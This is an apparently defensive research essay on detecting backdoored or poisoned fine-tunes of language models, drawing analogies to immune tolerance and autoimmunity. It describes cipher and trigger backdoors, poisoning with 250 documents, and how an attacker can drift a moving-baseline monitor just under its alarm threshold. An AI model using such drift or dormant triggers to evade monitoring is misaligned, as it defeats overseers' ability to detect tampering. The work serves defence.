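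Their auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic. Its tools let it read the training data, query the model before and after fine-tuning, write short programs and run a standard test of 330 harmful requests. It could also adapt this test to a suspected attack, for instance by adding a trigger to each request. At the end, it gave the update a risk score from 0 to 10.

The researchers prepared eight models with known attacks and five benign ones, and had the agent audit each model 20 times. With all the tools, and with a score of 9 or more counting as a flag, it flagged 56.2% of the audits of attacked models and 1% of the audits of benign ones. The results varied greatly with the tools:

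| What the agent could use | Attacked models' audits flagged, at 1% false positives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 0.563 |
| The standard test of harmful requests | 19.4% | 0.761 |
| The training data | 23.1% | 0.849 |
| The training data and questions | 20.3% | 0.788 |
| The training data, questions and the adapted test | 47.7% | 0.865 |
| All tools | 56.2% | 0.811 |

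Questions alone were nearly useless because many attacks produce no harmful output until someone asks in the right way. One model had learned to answer harmful requests only when they were written in a secret cipher. The agent worked out the cipher from a few training examples and used it to ask how to make a bomb. The original model gave a confused reply, but the fine-tuned one gave instructions in the same cipher. In another case, the agent found a backdoor's trigger in the training data and confirmed that it turned off the model's safeguards.

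The agent did worst on a model trained only on lists of numbers written by another, badly behaved model. Such lists can pass on that behaviour even though a reader would see nothing harmful in them. When the agent did flag this update, it was often wrong about how the attack worked.

The 1% false positive rate is uncertain because it comes from one flag in 100 repeated audits of only five models. Even if all 100 audits had been independent, the true rate could be as high as 4.7% at 95% confidence. The threshold also came from the same audits as the results. Raising it enough to remove the single false flag would have reduced detection from 56.2% to 6.2%.

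The five benign models were difficult cases. One had learned Kashmiri, a language with little training data, and occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very coherent or helpful. Another had learned about proteins and diseases, and the agent often gave this model a high score because it mistook the training data for false medical information. A third had learned to write insecure code for teaching purposes. Egler and colleagues acknowledge that some of these suspicions were justified, and that a capable auditor can get even a benign model to misbehave. Using harm as the criterion therefore produces its own false alarms, some of which involve real harm that nobody intended.

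A buyer who receives only the finished weights could not do most of this. Without the training data, the agent would not have known the cipher or where to look for the trigger.

### A dormant backdoor does no visible harm

Testing for harm works worst against backdoors, the attack that matters most here. Li and colleagues planted one that was triggered by a long Shakespeare-style quotation, using 20 poisoned examples among 440. With the quotation present, the fine-tuned Llama model complied with 82% of harmful requests and the Qwen model with 56%. Without it, both models refused all 50 requests, so an auditor who compared them with their base models on harmful requests without the quotation would have found no damage.

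More tests of the same kind help only if some of them happen to contain the trigger. If a share q of test prompts contains it by chance, the probability that at least one of n prompts does is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If a phrase occurs in one prompt in 100,000, a set of 10,000 prompts has less than a 10% chance of including it. For a specific quotation of about 60 tokens, the chance is practically zero.

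Testing for harm catches the clumsiest backdoors but misses the best ones. In another experiment, Li and colleagues backdoored five models that operate a computer, so that a trigger phrase would make them download malicious software. When half the training examples were poisoned, all five models obeyed the trigger every time, but four of them also tried the download in 70% to 100% of ordinary tasks, so any basic test would have exposed them. With a sixth of the examples poisoned, the smallest model obeyed the trigger 90% of the time and never misbehaved without it.

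The comparison with immunity is misleading on this point. Most microbes have to multiply, which eventually damages cells, but a backdoor can stay inactive indefinitely without using anything up. Some viruses also lie dormant, as herpes simplex can for years in nerve cells. When the virus becomes active again, though, the immune system usually has time to respond before the damage is serious, whereas a backdoor may do everything it was built to do in one request.

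Copying the two-signal rule literally would make matters worse, because under that rule recognition without damage leads to tolerance. A monitor that flagged a suspicious change, detected no harm for a month and then began to ignore the change would help the attacker. The absence of harm in ordinary use should count for very little as evidence that a model has no backdoor.

### When a second test helps

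A signal of harm can still be valuable in combination with another test. In the earlier example, 10 of 10,000 updates were poisoned, and the first test produced about 8.5 correct flags and 220 false ones. What a second test adds depends on how it behaves on those 228 updates. If t₂ is the share of the correctly flagged updates that it flags again, and f₂ the share of the falsely flagged ones, then

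$$\text{odds after both tests} = \text{odds after the first test} \times \frac{t_2}{f_2}.$$

If a second test has the same rates (t₂ = 0.85 and f₂ = 0.022) and its errors are independent of the first test's, it multiplies the odds of 1 to 26 by about 39. The odds become roughly 3 to 2, which is a precision of 60%.

Suppose instead that the second test repeats five of every seven false flags from the first. Then about 157 clean updates fail both tests. Even if the second test confirms every correct flag, only 8.5 of about 165 flags are right, or 5%. The odds that a flag is right have improved by a factor of just 1.4. This version of the second test could have the same overall false positive rate on clean updates as the earlier version, but it is more often wrong about the same updates as the first test.

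Repeating a test can help when its errors vary from one run to the next. In one version of their method, Egler and colleagues had the agent audit a model ten separate times, then gave the results to an eleventh agent for a final verdict. With access only to the training data and the two models, this raised detection from 5.6% to 49.4% with no false flags, though AUROC rose only from 0.788 to 0.843. A single audit may focus on a few misleading examples, and ten audits are less likely to all make the same mistake. But repetition cannot remove an error that all the audits share. If the Kashmiri model does refuse less often, a hundred audits may all find that loss without showing who caused it.

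A second test should therefore measure something different, because two detectors that both look for unusual weights are likely to be wrong about the same unusual but honest updates. A test of refusals has other causes of error, though there is some overlap. For example, a customer who trains too long on a small dataset might both move the weights in an unusual way and weaken the refusals.

Requiring both tests to raise an alarm is also risky. If the second test consists of ordinary harmful requests, it will miss the dormant backdoors that the first correctly flagged. It is better to use the first test's results to decide where to look in the second, as Egler and colleagues' agent did with the training data. A candidate trigger word from Khilar's method can also guide the second test. A legitimate update that the first test flagged because of its learning rate should pass the second, since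 the word would not change the model's behaviour. A poisoned update would probably fail, provided that the word alone triggers the backdoor and the auditor recognises the resulting harm.

### Quarantine before rejection

An unusual change or a sign of harm is enough to *quarantine* an update, but neither is enough on its own to reject it as tampered with. During quarantine, the owner keeps the old model in service and runs the new one where it cannot reach customers, real data or the open internet. If the weights look unusual but the model behaves well, the auditor should search for a trigger, because a backdoored model would also behave well until it meets one. If refusals have weakened but nothing points to a hidden rule, the owner can ask how the supplier trained the model, repair the damage and test again. The owner can decide that the model isn't ready without first settling whether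 the damage was deliberate.

This is affordable if the first round of further tests is automatic. Egler and colleagues put the cost of one of their simpler audits at about $1, while the fine-tuning itself cost an average of $120. Auditing all 228 flagged updates ten times each would cost about $2,300, far less than a year of a specialist's time. The specialist could then concentrate on the updates that remained suspicious.

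Quarantine also delays the update, which matters most when the update fixes a security fault in the model now in use. The owner should therefore set a time limit and decide in advance what happens when it expires. The owner could, for instance, let the new model handle low-risk requests while the tests continue. An update that passes these tests should not go onto a permanent list of trusted changes, because the auditor will need to test it again if someone later finds a new candidate trigger.

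## Gradual change, and baselines that are allowed to move

A model that its owner retrains every week drifts away from its original baseline, even if all the training is legitimate. One remedy is to update the baseline as the model changes, so that the monitor reacts only to change that is fast compared with recent change. Thomas Pradeu and two immunologists proposed that the immune system works in much the same way. However, an attacker who alters the model slowly enough can shift the baseline too and avoid detection.

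### Immune cells that adapt to what persists

*The speed of change* (Pradeu, Jaeger and Vivier, 2013) proposes the *discontinuity theory*, according to which an immune attack starts when the molecules that immune cells meet change abruptly, whether the new molecules are foreign or the body's own. The theory also holds that the cells come to tolerate slow changes and new molecules that stay around for a long time.

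Some of the best evidence comes from *natural killer cells*, white blood cells that kill infected and cancerous cells. Healthy cells carry surface proteins called MHC class I, which hold natural killer cells back. Some viruses make infected cells lose these proteins, and natural killer cells then attack. But natural killer cells that develop in mice without MHC class I tolerate cells that lack it, and normal natural killer cells become tolerant too after researchers transfer them into these mice. Pradeu and Vivier (2016), in *The discontinuity theory of immunity*, point out that natural killer cells destroy cells without MHC class I within a few hours but take several days to adapt to its lasting absence. A sudden loss therefore leads to an attack before tolerance can develop.

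Macrophages, which swallow microbes and debris, also adapt. They normally swallow red blood cells that lack a protein called CD47, but macrophages from mice that never had CD47 do not. Macrophages exposed to a small dose of lipopolysaccharide, a bacterial molecule, respond less to later doses.

Pradeu and colleagues also wrote the theory as a formula. Let E(t) be the strength of a stimulus at time step t, and ΔE(t) its change since the previous step. The response is

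$$R(t) = T\Big(\frac{1}{\delta}\sum_{i=0}^{\delta}|\Delta E(t-i)|\Big), \qquad T(x) = \frac{\alpha}{1+e^{-\mu(x-\tau)}}.$$

The sum adds the recent changes, and δ sets how far back the cell's memory goes. The function T is an S-shaped curve that stays near zero for small changes and levels off at α for large ones. With the paper's example values (α = 100, μ = 1, τ = 5) and a memory of ten steps, a stimulus that rises by 100 in a single step produces a response of about 99. The same rise spread evenly over 100 steps produces a response of about 2. In both cases the response falls back almost to zero once the stimulus settles at its new level, 100 higher than before. The researchers compared the formula with one measured response of mouse natural killer cells, so the formula illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

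### Slow tumours and chronic infections

The theory accounts for tumours better than the danger model does. Tumour cells display abnormal molecules, which can start an immune attack, but the attack weakens if the tumour persists. T cells that meet the same antigen for a long time, in a tumour or a chronic viral infection, gradually lose their ability to fight it, which immunologists call *exhaustion*. Exhausted T cells display more inhibitory receptors, and cancer drugs called checkpoint inhibitors block these receptors or the molecules that bind them.

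Pradeu and Vivier take the success of these drugs as evidence that doctors can reintroduce discontinuity. This seems a stretch, because the drugs release a brake on the T cells and don't make the tumour's antigens change any faster. The drugs do show that tolerating something persistent can be a mistake. A tumour may kill the patient even though nothing about it is new compared with recent weeks.

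Puberty, pregnancy and tadpole metamorphosis are harder for the theory to explain, because they change the body greatly without provoking an immune attack. Pradeu and colleagues predict that the immune system meets the new molecules gradually and in small quantities, which favours regulation over attack. Lasting autoimmune disease poses the opposite problem, because the attack continues even though its target persists. They suggest that the target keeps changing, or that the immune system's contact with it is intermittent. In 2016 Pradeu and Vivier still described this as a question for further study. Until somebody measures such fluctuations independently of the disease, the explanation risks being circular, which is the flaw Pradeu and Cooper found in the danger model.

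Slow exposure doesn't always bring tolerance either. The review *T cell decision-making decodes the dynamic antigenic landscape* (Eizenberg-Magar, Dayan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of allergens, which usually arrive in low doses over weeks or months but still make some people allergic.

An experiment on mice by Johansen, Bot and colleagues (2008), *Antigen kinetics determines immune reactivity*, gives the theory mixed support. According to the review *Harnessing Biomaterials to Engineer the Lymph Node Microenvironment for Immunity or Tolerance*, the mice received a vaccine as one large dose or as a series of equal, shrinking or exponentially growing doses. Only the growing doses significantly strengthened their killer T cell response. Timing mattered, but if abruptness were all that counted, the single large dose should have worked best, because it was the most abrupt of the four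 schedules.

Mathematical models suggest why growth might matter. In *Dynamical model and geometric insights in the discontinuity theory of immunity*, Mauffette Denis, Mochulska and colleagues (2025) simulated an infection, the T cells that attack it and the T cells that restrain the attack. When the infection started small, the outcome depended only on its growth rate. The simulated immune system eliminated fast-growing infections, while slow-growing ones became chronic. The system also eliminated any infection that started large enough. In some conditions, a slow-growing infection weakened the response to a fast-growing one.

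These results come from equations, and Eizenberg-Magar and colleagues say experimental work on changing antigen levels is limited. We can reasonably conclude that immune cells respond to the rate of change, among other things, but not that it governs all immune responses.

### Tolerance acquired after birth

Adapting to something new depends partly on specialised cells. In 1995, when many researchers believed that tolerance came only from deletion in the thymus, Shimon Sakaguchi discovered a class of T cells that protect the body from autoimmune disease. In 2001, Mary Brunkow and Fred Ramsdell found that a strain of mice prone to autoimmune disease had a mutation in a gene they named *Foxp3*, and that mutations in the human version cause the serious autoimmune disease IPEX. Two years later, Sakaguchi showed that *Foxp3* governs the development of the cells he had discovered, now called *regulatory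 T cells*. *The 2025 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* (Karolinska Institutet, 2025) explains that the three shared the prize for this work on tolerance outside the thymus.

Persistent contact with an antigen can produce regulatory T cells, which release substances that suppress other immune cells. Some of these regulatory cells remain in the tissue and continue to suppress attacks there. This tolerance therefore has to be maintained continuously, and the cells that could attack may still be present. A monitor with a moving baseline has no equivalent, because each update discards the earlier definition of normal.

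Tolerance of gut microbes also depends on the animal's age when they arrive. Mice raised without microbes accumulate too many of certain T cells in the gut and lungs and develop worse inflammation there. Microbes given soon after birth prevent this, but the same microbes given in adulthood do not. Gut microbes normally multiply when young mice begin to eat solid food, which causes a strong, temporary immune response and the production of regulatory T cells. Mice that miss this stage are more prone to inflammation later. The change of diet is fairly abrupt, so slow arrival can't fully explain why the body tolerates these microbes.

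A monitor whose baseline stays fixed after a learning period, like Hofmeyr's network monitor, raises alarms at later legitimate changes. Continually updating the baseline avoids those alarms, but it means a backdoor can become part of the baseline at any time, not just during the learning period.

### How far a patient attacker can lead a baseline

Suppose that a company fine-tunes its model every week and that its monitor reduces each version to a single number x, such as the average of one activation over a fixed set of prompts. The monitor raises an alarm if the gap between x and a baseline b is larger than r. It then moves the baseline a fraction a of the way towards the new value:

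$$b_{t+1} = b_t + a\,(x_t - b_t).$$

If a is 0, the baseline never moves. If a is 1, the monitor compares each version only with the one before.

Now let x rise by d with every update, and let g be the gap between x and b. Each week the baseline makes up a fraction a of the old gap and the model adds d to it:

$$g_{t+1} = (1-a)\,g_t + d.$$

The gap stops growing when these two amounts are equal, which happens at g = d/a. A gap that starts at zero approaches this value from below and never exceeds it. The monitor therefore stays silent as long as

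$$d \le a \times r.$$

With a = 0.1 and r = 1, any drift of up to 0.1 per update passes. A single jump of 1.01 would raise the alarm, but fifty updates of 0.1 each take the model a distance of 5 from its starting point, five times the threshold, while the gap stays just under 1.

The calculation is the same whether the drift comes from an attacker or from a growing share of medical questions in the training data. Lowering a to 0.01 would limit the drift that can pass the monitor to 0.01 per update, but the limit would also apply to legitimate drift.

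The monitor can also stop flagging a sudden change that persists. If x jumps by 5 and stays there, the monitor flags that update and the next 15, then stops because the baseline has moved to within 1 of the new value. Holding the baseline fixed after an alarm until someone has reviewed the update prevents this, though a legitimate jump will then keep raising alarms until the review. Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor of weight directions needs a similar precaution, because a second use of the same trigger could fall within its widened range unless someone removes confirmed attacks from the record.

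### The cost of a second, fixed baseline

The company could keep the moving baseline and add a fixed one with a wider threshold, say 3. The drift of 0.1 per update would then raise an alarm after about thirty updates. An attacker could still gradually move the model by almost 3 without raising an alarm, so the fixed baseline limits the damage but doesn't prevent it.

It also causes false alarms, because honest changes add up even when they have no common direction. Suppose that each honest update moves x up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The moving baseline falsely flags about 0.4% of updates, and this rate stays the same from year to year. But the typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of updates:

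| Honest updates since the start | Chance that the model is more than 3 from the fixed baseline |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 4.6% |
| 200 | 16% |
| 400 | 32% |

With one update a week, the false positive rate would exceed 4% after about two years. The false alarms would also come in runs, because a model that has drifted past the threshold usually stays there for a while.

Legitimate drift in one direction is even more certain to raise an alarm. At 0.05 per update, it never triggers an alarm against the moving baseline, but it crosses the fixed threshold after sixty updates, and every later update raises an alarm too. To prevent this, the company can have a specialist examine the model and, if it passes, make it the new fixed baseline. This would take one thorough review about every sixty updates, or slightly less than one a year, which is affordable. The review has to look for tampering,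 because if the specialist approves the model each time for working well, the fixed baseline becomes a moving baseline that is updated less often.

### Guarantees that depend on the attacker's share

An attacker who can measure the gap does slightly better than steady drift by placing every new observation just inside the threshold. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, proved that this is the best strategy against a common type of detector. The detector averages its training points and flags anything farther than a radius r from the average. If it bases the average on a window of fixed size n, each new point moves the average 1/n of the way, as in the formula above with a = 1/n. After i attack points, the average has moved

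$$\frac{i}{n}$$

radii towards the attacker's goal. For n = 10, fifty points move it five radii.

Changing which old point the detector forgets doesn't solve the problem. Kloft and Laskov tried replacing the old point most similar to the new one, which one might expect to preserve variety in the window. The attacker still made steady progress, and progressed even faster with high-dimensional data.

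A detector that keeps every past point is much harder to move. If it starts with n points and the attacker adds i more, its average shifts by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii, so a shift of five radii takes at least n(e⁵ − 1) points. For n = 10, that is about 1,474 points, compared with 50 for a detector that discards old ones. But as the stored data grows, new honest behaviour also has less effect on the average, which defeats the purpose of a moving baseline.

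The strongest guarantee requires honest data to keep arriving alongside the attacker's. Let ν be the attacker's share of new points. Each attack point pulls the average towards the goal, and each honest point pulls it back towards the honest average. The two pulls balance at an expected shift of

$$\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

radii, and the attacker can't get beyond this on average, however long the attack lasts. With 5% of the data, the limit is about 0.05 radii. An attacker who wanted to move the average by five radii would have to supply five-sixths of the data.

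This result assumes that the detector learns from every honest point. In practice, as the average moves, some honest points fall outside the radius and no longer pull the average back. Kloft and Laskov therefore have the detector reload an earlier safe state and stop learning for a while if the false positive rate exceeds a limit. With an attacker's share of 5% and a false positive limit of 0.5%, the bound on the shift rises only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii.

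They tested the analysis on 2,950 real web requests and 20 types of attack on web servers. When the attacker controlled all new data, an attack needed a number of points equal to at most 35% of the detector's window size. With honest traffic mixed in, the theory predicted that attackers would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack. In a simulation of an attack predicted to need 15.2%, the attacker failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%, close to the prediction. These small shares were enough because the attacks lay at most 0.18 radii outside the normal region.

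The guarantee is useful to a monitor that learns from many independent sources. Kloft and Laskov argue that supplying a large share of the traffic to a busy website would be expensive. Uploading many fine-tunes to a public hub may be much cheaper, so a monitor that learned from a hub would need to limit each supplier's contribution. If a single supplier provides every update, ν is 1 and the formula gives no limit.

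The proof also assumes that the average of the honest data stays the same. If a company's legitimate use of its model changes, honest points start to fall outside the radius and the false positive rate rises. The safeguard then restores the old state, so the detector stops learning when it most needs to adapt to the new use.

### Removing detectors that no longer fit

Jungwon Kim and Peter Bentley handled a changing self with *dynamic clonal selection*, an algorithm that maintains a population of detectors, like those of negative selection, and changes its members over time. *Designing an Artificial Immune System inspired Intrusion Detection System* (Anderson, Mittal and colleagues, 2022) describes extensions of the algorithm. One removes detectors that are no longer valid or that react badly to new data. Another adds a *gene library*, which stores earlier detectors so that the algorithm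 can create new ones from them instead of from random strings.

Suppose a detector flags large uploads at night, and the company then starts making nightly backups. Removing the detector would stop a false alarm every night, but if an intruder was making the uploads, removing it would hide the theft. The library might later help rebuild the detector, provided somebody realised it had been right. The algorithm makes it easier to act on a decision about what has become normal, but that decision has to come from outside the algorithm.

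### A backdoor from 250 documents

The drift calculation assumes that tampering moves the number the monitor measures, but poisoning may hardly move it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each document contained some ordinary text, a trigger and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

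The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which for these models would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

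Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The model behaved normally without the trigger, and the attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

Spreading poisoned examples over more training steps may even help the attacker. In experiments with a backdoor that switches the model from English to German, the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same training step. The researchers suspect that the model has to see poisoned examples in a certain number of separate steps to learn the backdoor. They don't expect realistic attacks to be dense enough for this to matter, but the result gives attackers no reason to poison the model quickly.

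These results count against treating the size or speed of a change as a sign of tampering. As an honest dataset grows, it probably changes the weights more, while the amount of poison needed stays about the same, so the attacker's part of the weight difference should become harder to notice. This is an inference, because the experiments measured the models' behaviour, not their weights. A monitor of ordinary behaviour has a harder task, because a dormant backdoor may cause no drift on prompts without the trigger.

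An attacker might also divide the poisoned documents among several updates, for example 25 in each of ten. Souly and colleagues did not test this, but they found that further training on clean data weakened the language-switching backdoor only slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Small contributions might therefore add up. They also tested only simple backdoors and did not check whether those planted at the start survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

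Legitimate updates are often large and sudden. A company that teaches its model Finnish in one week may well set off a monitor that looks for abrupt change. If an attacker had slipped 250 poisoned documents into the Finnish training data, the alarm would probably look much the same, and a reviewer who knew about the Finnish training might dismiss it.

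## Autoimmunity: why clean models are flagged

Autoimmune disease has several causes, which call for different treatments. The thymus may fail to display one of the body's proteins to developing T cells. A microbe may resemble one of those proteins, a chemical reaction may alter one, or the cells that restrain immune attacks may be missing. If false alarms about clean models also have several causes, collecting more reference updates will prevent only some of the alarms.

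### Clean models that half the teams misjudged

When only one detector flags a clean model, that detector may be at fault. Reese and colleagues report that analysts of the TrojAI competitions therefore looked for clean models that many teams had flagged. For each of 12 rounds, the analysts took every team's best detector, counted a probability above 50% as a flag, and picked out the clean models flagged by at least half the teams.

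These models made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in nine rounds. The other three rounds had only one or two each, too few to analyse. Across all 12 rounds, they made up 126 of 1,730 clean models, or 7%.

Some of this agreement could be coincidence. If four teams each flagged 10% of clean models independently, at least two would be wrong about the same model in 5% of cases. If each flagged 17%, the figure would be 14%. The percentages alone therefore don't show that the misjudged models had anything in common.

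The analysts checked this by comparing the misjudged models' training settings with those of 10,000 random sets of clean models from the same round. In round 4, adversarial training stood out. The six misjudged models tended to have had a stronger form of *adversarial training*, which shows a model inputs altered to mislead it so that it learns to resist them, than the other clean models. In round 5, adversarial training stood out again, and half of the 36 misjudged models had been trained on the same one of the round's 11 datasets, a collection of Amazon reviews of groceries and gourmet food. In rounds 6 and 9, the misjudged models were also disproportionately trained on particular datasets.

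None of this establishes a cause. The patterns did not appear in every round, and most detectors correctly judged many other models with the same settings. The analysts tested many settings, and at their 95% threshold about one in twenty would stand out by chance. They also did not show that the misjudged models had any weakness.

Reese and colleagues suggest two explanations for the role of the datasets. The reviews may have taught the models shortcuts that work like triggers, or they may have differed so much from the other data that the detectors did not work reliably on models trained on them. The second explanation resembles the best-understood form of autoimmunity.

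### A protein that the thymus never displayed

People without a working *AIRE* gene lack many proteins in the thymus, but one missing protein can be enough to cause autoimmune disease, as Jason DeVoss and colleagues showed in a mouse experiment published in 2006. The protein they studied normally occurs in the retina and, because of *AIRE*, in the thymus. They took thymuses from mice that couldn't make the protein and transplanted them into mice that made it in their eyes. *AIRE* worked normally in the transplanted thymuses, but the mice still developed autoimmune inflammation of the eye.

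A detector's reference updates correspond to the proteins on display, and a gap among them can cause the same error. For example, Khilar's detector raised false alarms on models trained at a lower learning rate. It raised none on GPT-2 or Qwen models, but its threshold for Qwen came from a single clean model, which gives very little evidence of how much legitimate Qwen updates vary.

A gap in the reference updates can mislead a reviewer. Bulut gave a language model summaries containing two tables, one of which lists the 40 tokens with the highest product of three factors. One factor is the share of 30 reference updates that do *not* strongly affect the token. If all the references concerned web requests and a supplier delivered an honest update for medical notes, medical terms would get the maximum score on that factor, so they would tend to rank near the top of the table. The reviewer might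 recognise them as harmless, but Bulut did not test this.

Bulut tested one difficult type of clean update. Its training answers contained addresses ending in ".invalid" as often as a backdoored update's did, but only where the task asked for them. The reviewer flagged few of these updates (2 of 320 and 3 of 320 in two versions of the test), but only 2 of 736 summaries of such updates listed the word "invalid". The result mainly shows that the summaries leave out words a model has merely seen in training, and is weaker evidence of whether the reviewer could have judged those words correctly.

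In both *AIRE* deficiency and the flagging of clean models, a system learns what is normal from a sample that lacks something legitimate, and adding the missing item should prevent the error. This is harder for the auditor than for the thymus, because nobody has a complete list of the fine-tunes that customers might legitimately order. The cells of the thymus carry the genes for practically all of the body's own proteins, and *AIRE* can draw on those.

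### Honest participants with unusual data

The same problem can arise when a system has no separate set of references and compares updates with one another instead. In *federated learning*, many participants, such as hospitals, train a shared model on their own data and send their updates to a server, which combines them. If the server simply averaged the updates, a single malicious participant could shift the model as far as they liked. Researchers have developed rules that limit the influence of outliers. One rule takes the median of the proposed changes to each weight. Another, called Krum, uses only the update that lies closest to its nearest neighbours.

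These rules can ignore honest participants. Suppose nine hospitals, none of them an attacker, propose changes to one weight. Five want to raise it by 1 and four want to lower it by 1, because they treat different patients. The average change is about 0.11, but the median is 1, so the four hospitals have no influence.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, measured the effect with 20 simulated participants who trained a model to read handwritten digits. There were no attackers. Some digits were much rarer than others, and in one version of the test each participant had a different mix of them:

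| How the server combined the updates | Accuracy when participants had similar data | Accuracy when they had different data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% |
| Median for each weight | 97.7% | 80.4% |
| Geometric median of whole updates | 98.6% | 82.6% |
| Average with a limit on each update's pull | 98.8% | 98.8% |

An accuracy below 90% meant that the model had learned only the two or three most common digits. The defences had discarded the rarer ones, and when participants held different data, three of the four defences did worse than no defence. Attackers can make this worse by sending only updates that an honest participant might have sent. In a test where participants held different data and a fifth of them copied one honest participant's update, Krum's accuracy fell to 37%.

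Karimireddy and colleagues address this with *bucketing*, which divides the updates into small random groups, averages each group and applies the rule to the averages. Averaging groups of s updates reduces the variance between honest contributions by a factor of s, so fewer of them look like outliers. But one attacker contaminates the average of its whole group, so with 20 participants, two attackers and groups of two, the contaminated share can rise from 10% of the updates to 20% of the averages.

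This remedy is of little use to a company that has to accept or reject one supplier's update, because averaging hides which supplier sent what. Limiting each update's influence worked well in the table, but it has no obvious equivalent for a company buying a finished model. The buyer can only run the model or reject it, and can't dilute an odd contribution among 19 others as a server can.

### Molecular mimicry and natural backdoors

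The other explanation for TrojAI's misjudged models was that they had learned real shortcuts. Immunologists have a related idea called *molecular mimicry*, in which a receptor that fits part of a microbe also fits one of the body's own molecules.

Some of the best evidence concerns multiple sclerosis, a disease in which immune cells damage the insulation around nerve fibres. In 2022 Kjetil Bjornevik and colleagues studied more than 10 million members of the US military, 955 of whom developed the disease during their service. Infection with the Epstein-Barr virus raised the risk 32-fold, while infection with another common virus of the same family did not. Blood levels of a marker of nerve damage also rose only after Epstein-Barr infection. In the same year, Tobias Lanz and colleagues found an antibody in a patient's spinal fluid that binds both a protein of this virus and GlialCAM, a protein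 of the brain and spinal cord. Injecting the viral protein into mice worsened a disease similar to multiple sclerosis.

The first study is strong evidence that the virus contributes to multiple sclerosis, and the second shows how it might do so in some patients. Mimicry can't be the whole explanation, because about 95% of adults carry the virus and very few of them develop the disease.

Natural backdoors resemble planted ones closely enough to fool detectors. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a clean image classifier that distinguishes hummingbirds from juncos, which are small songbirds. Pasting a tiny patch resembling a junco's eye and beak into the corner of hummingbird photographs made the classifier label 78% of them as juncos. Nobody had planted this backdoor, and one would expect a classifier to use features such as eyes and beaks to tell birds apart.

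In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found 315 such weaknesses in 56 clean models from the internet, most of them image classifiers. Every model had at least one. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made one classifier give the same wrong answer on 94% of 50,000 test images. Inserting the word "tomatoes" into film reviews turned 90% of another model's positive verdicts negative.

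The total depends on what counts as a backdoor. Tao and colleagues require that the model otherwise works well, that the same change misleads it on most inputs, and that a person would still classify the altered input as before. Since they can't ask a person every time, they limit the size of the change. This admits some doubtful cases, such as a type of trigger that replaces half the picture with part of another. It succeeded almost every time on the 20 classifiers that the paper lists for small photographs, but a person might hesitate over such a picture too, so the small patches are much better evidence.

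The weaknesses seem to come mainly from the training data. Triggers that Tao and colleagues built using three models also worked on other models with different designs trained on the same data. Most succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

### How many false alarms do natural backdoors cause?

Natural backdoors can cause a scanner that searches for triggers to flag many clean models. Liu and colleagues ran such a scanner on the 552 clean models from TrojAI's second round. The planted triggers in that round covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, so the scanner had to allow large triggers to find them all. But the more pixels it could use, the more natural triggers it found. With a limit of 3,200 pixels, it flagged over 400 of the 552 models.

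By contrast, Reese and colleagues report that only 2 of the 72 clean test models in the same round were misclassified by at least half the teams. The two findings are compatible, because the teams had tuned their best detectors for the competition and did not all search for triggers. Natural backdoors can ruin one kind of detector without affecting the others much.

The TrojAI analysts tested the connection directly in round 11, which used pictures of traffic signs. They searched clean and poisoned models for patches of the same shape and size as the planted triggers. Apart from patches that rediscovered a planted trigger, none worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. They concluded that natural weaknesses did not appear to have distorted the competition's results.

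That conclusion may not hold for the other rounds. In round 11, at least half the teams misjudged only one of 108 clean models, so natural weaknesses had little error to explain. The models had also received adversarial training of varying strength, which may be why their natural triggers were less reliable than the ones Tao and colleagues found. A better test would search for triggers in the 36 misjudged models of round 5, although those models process text, which is harder to search.

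Liu and colleagues tried to distinguish the two kinds of trigger with a second check. Suppose a scanner has found a patch that makes the model label hummingbirds as juncos.

1. Find the smallest set of internal units that distinguishes the two birds. Copying the activations of these units from junco pictures to hummingbird pictures must change the answer to "junco", and copying them the other way must change it to "hummingbird".
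2. Find the corresponding set for hummingbird pictures with and without the patch.
3. Compare the two sets. If they largely overlap, the patch consists of features that normally distinguish the birds, so treat it as natural. Otherwise treat it as planted.

On models from three TrojAI rounds, this check removed between 78% and 100% of one scanner's false positives, while false negatives rose by up to 30%. That tradeoff is worthwhile where false alarms are common. But the check needs clean images of every class, and an attacker could build a trigger from features that normally distinguish the classes. It also has no direct equivalent for a language model that writes free text.

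The comparison with mimicry fails because a natural trigger changes the model's answer, just as a planted one does. GlialCAM resembles the viral protein only in the part that the antibody binds, and it does nothing a virus does. A natural trigger is more like a weak spot that an infection could exploit than a harmless lookalike.

### Proteins altered after they are made

In rheumatoid arthritis, the immune system often attacks proteins that have changed chemically. An enzyme converts arginine, one of the building blocks of proteins, into citrulline. This change removes a positive charge and can alter the protein's shape. About two-thirds of patients have antibodies that bind these altered proteins but usually not the originals. The antibodies are rare in healthy people and often appear years before the first symptoms.

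Smoking promotes this chemical change in the lungs. In 2006 Lars Klareskog and colleagues reported that smokers with two copies of certain immune gene variants had 21 times the risk of this form of arthritis of non-smokers with none. So there is good evidence that altered proteins are involved, although immunologists still debate how much of the joint damage the antibodies cause. Citrulline also forms in healthy skin and in many kinds of inflammation without leading to arthritis, so an altered protein alone doesn't cause the disease.

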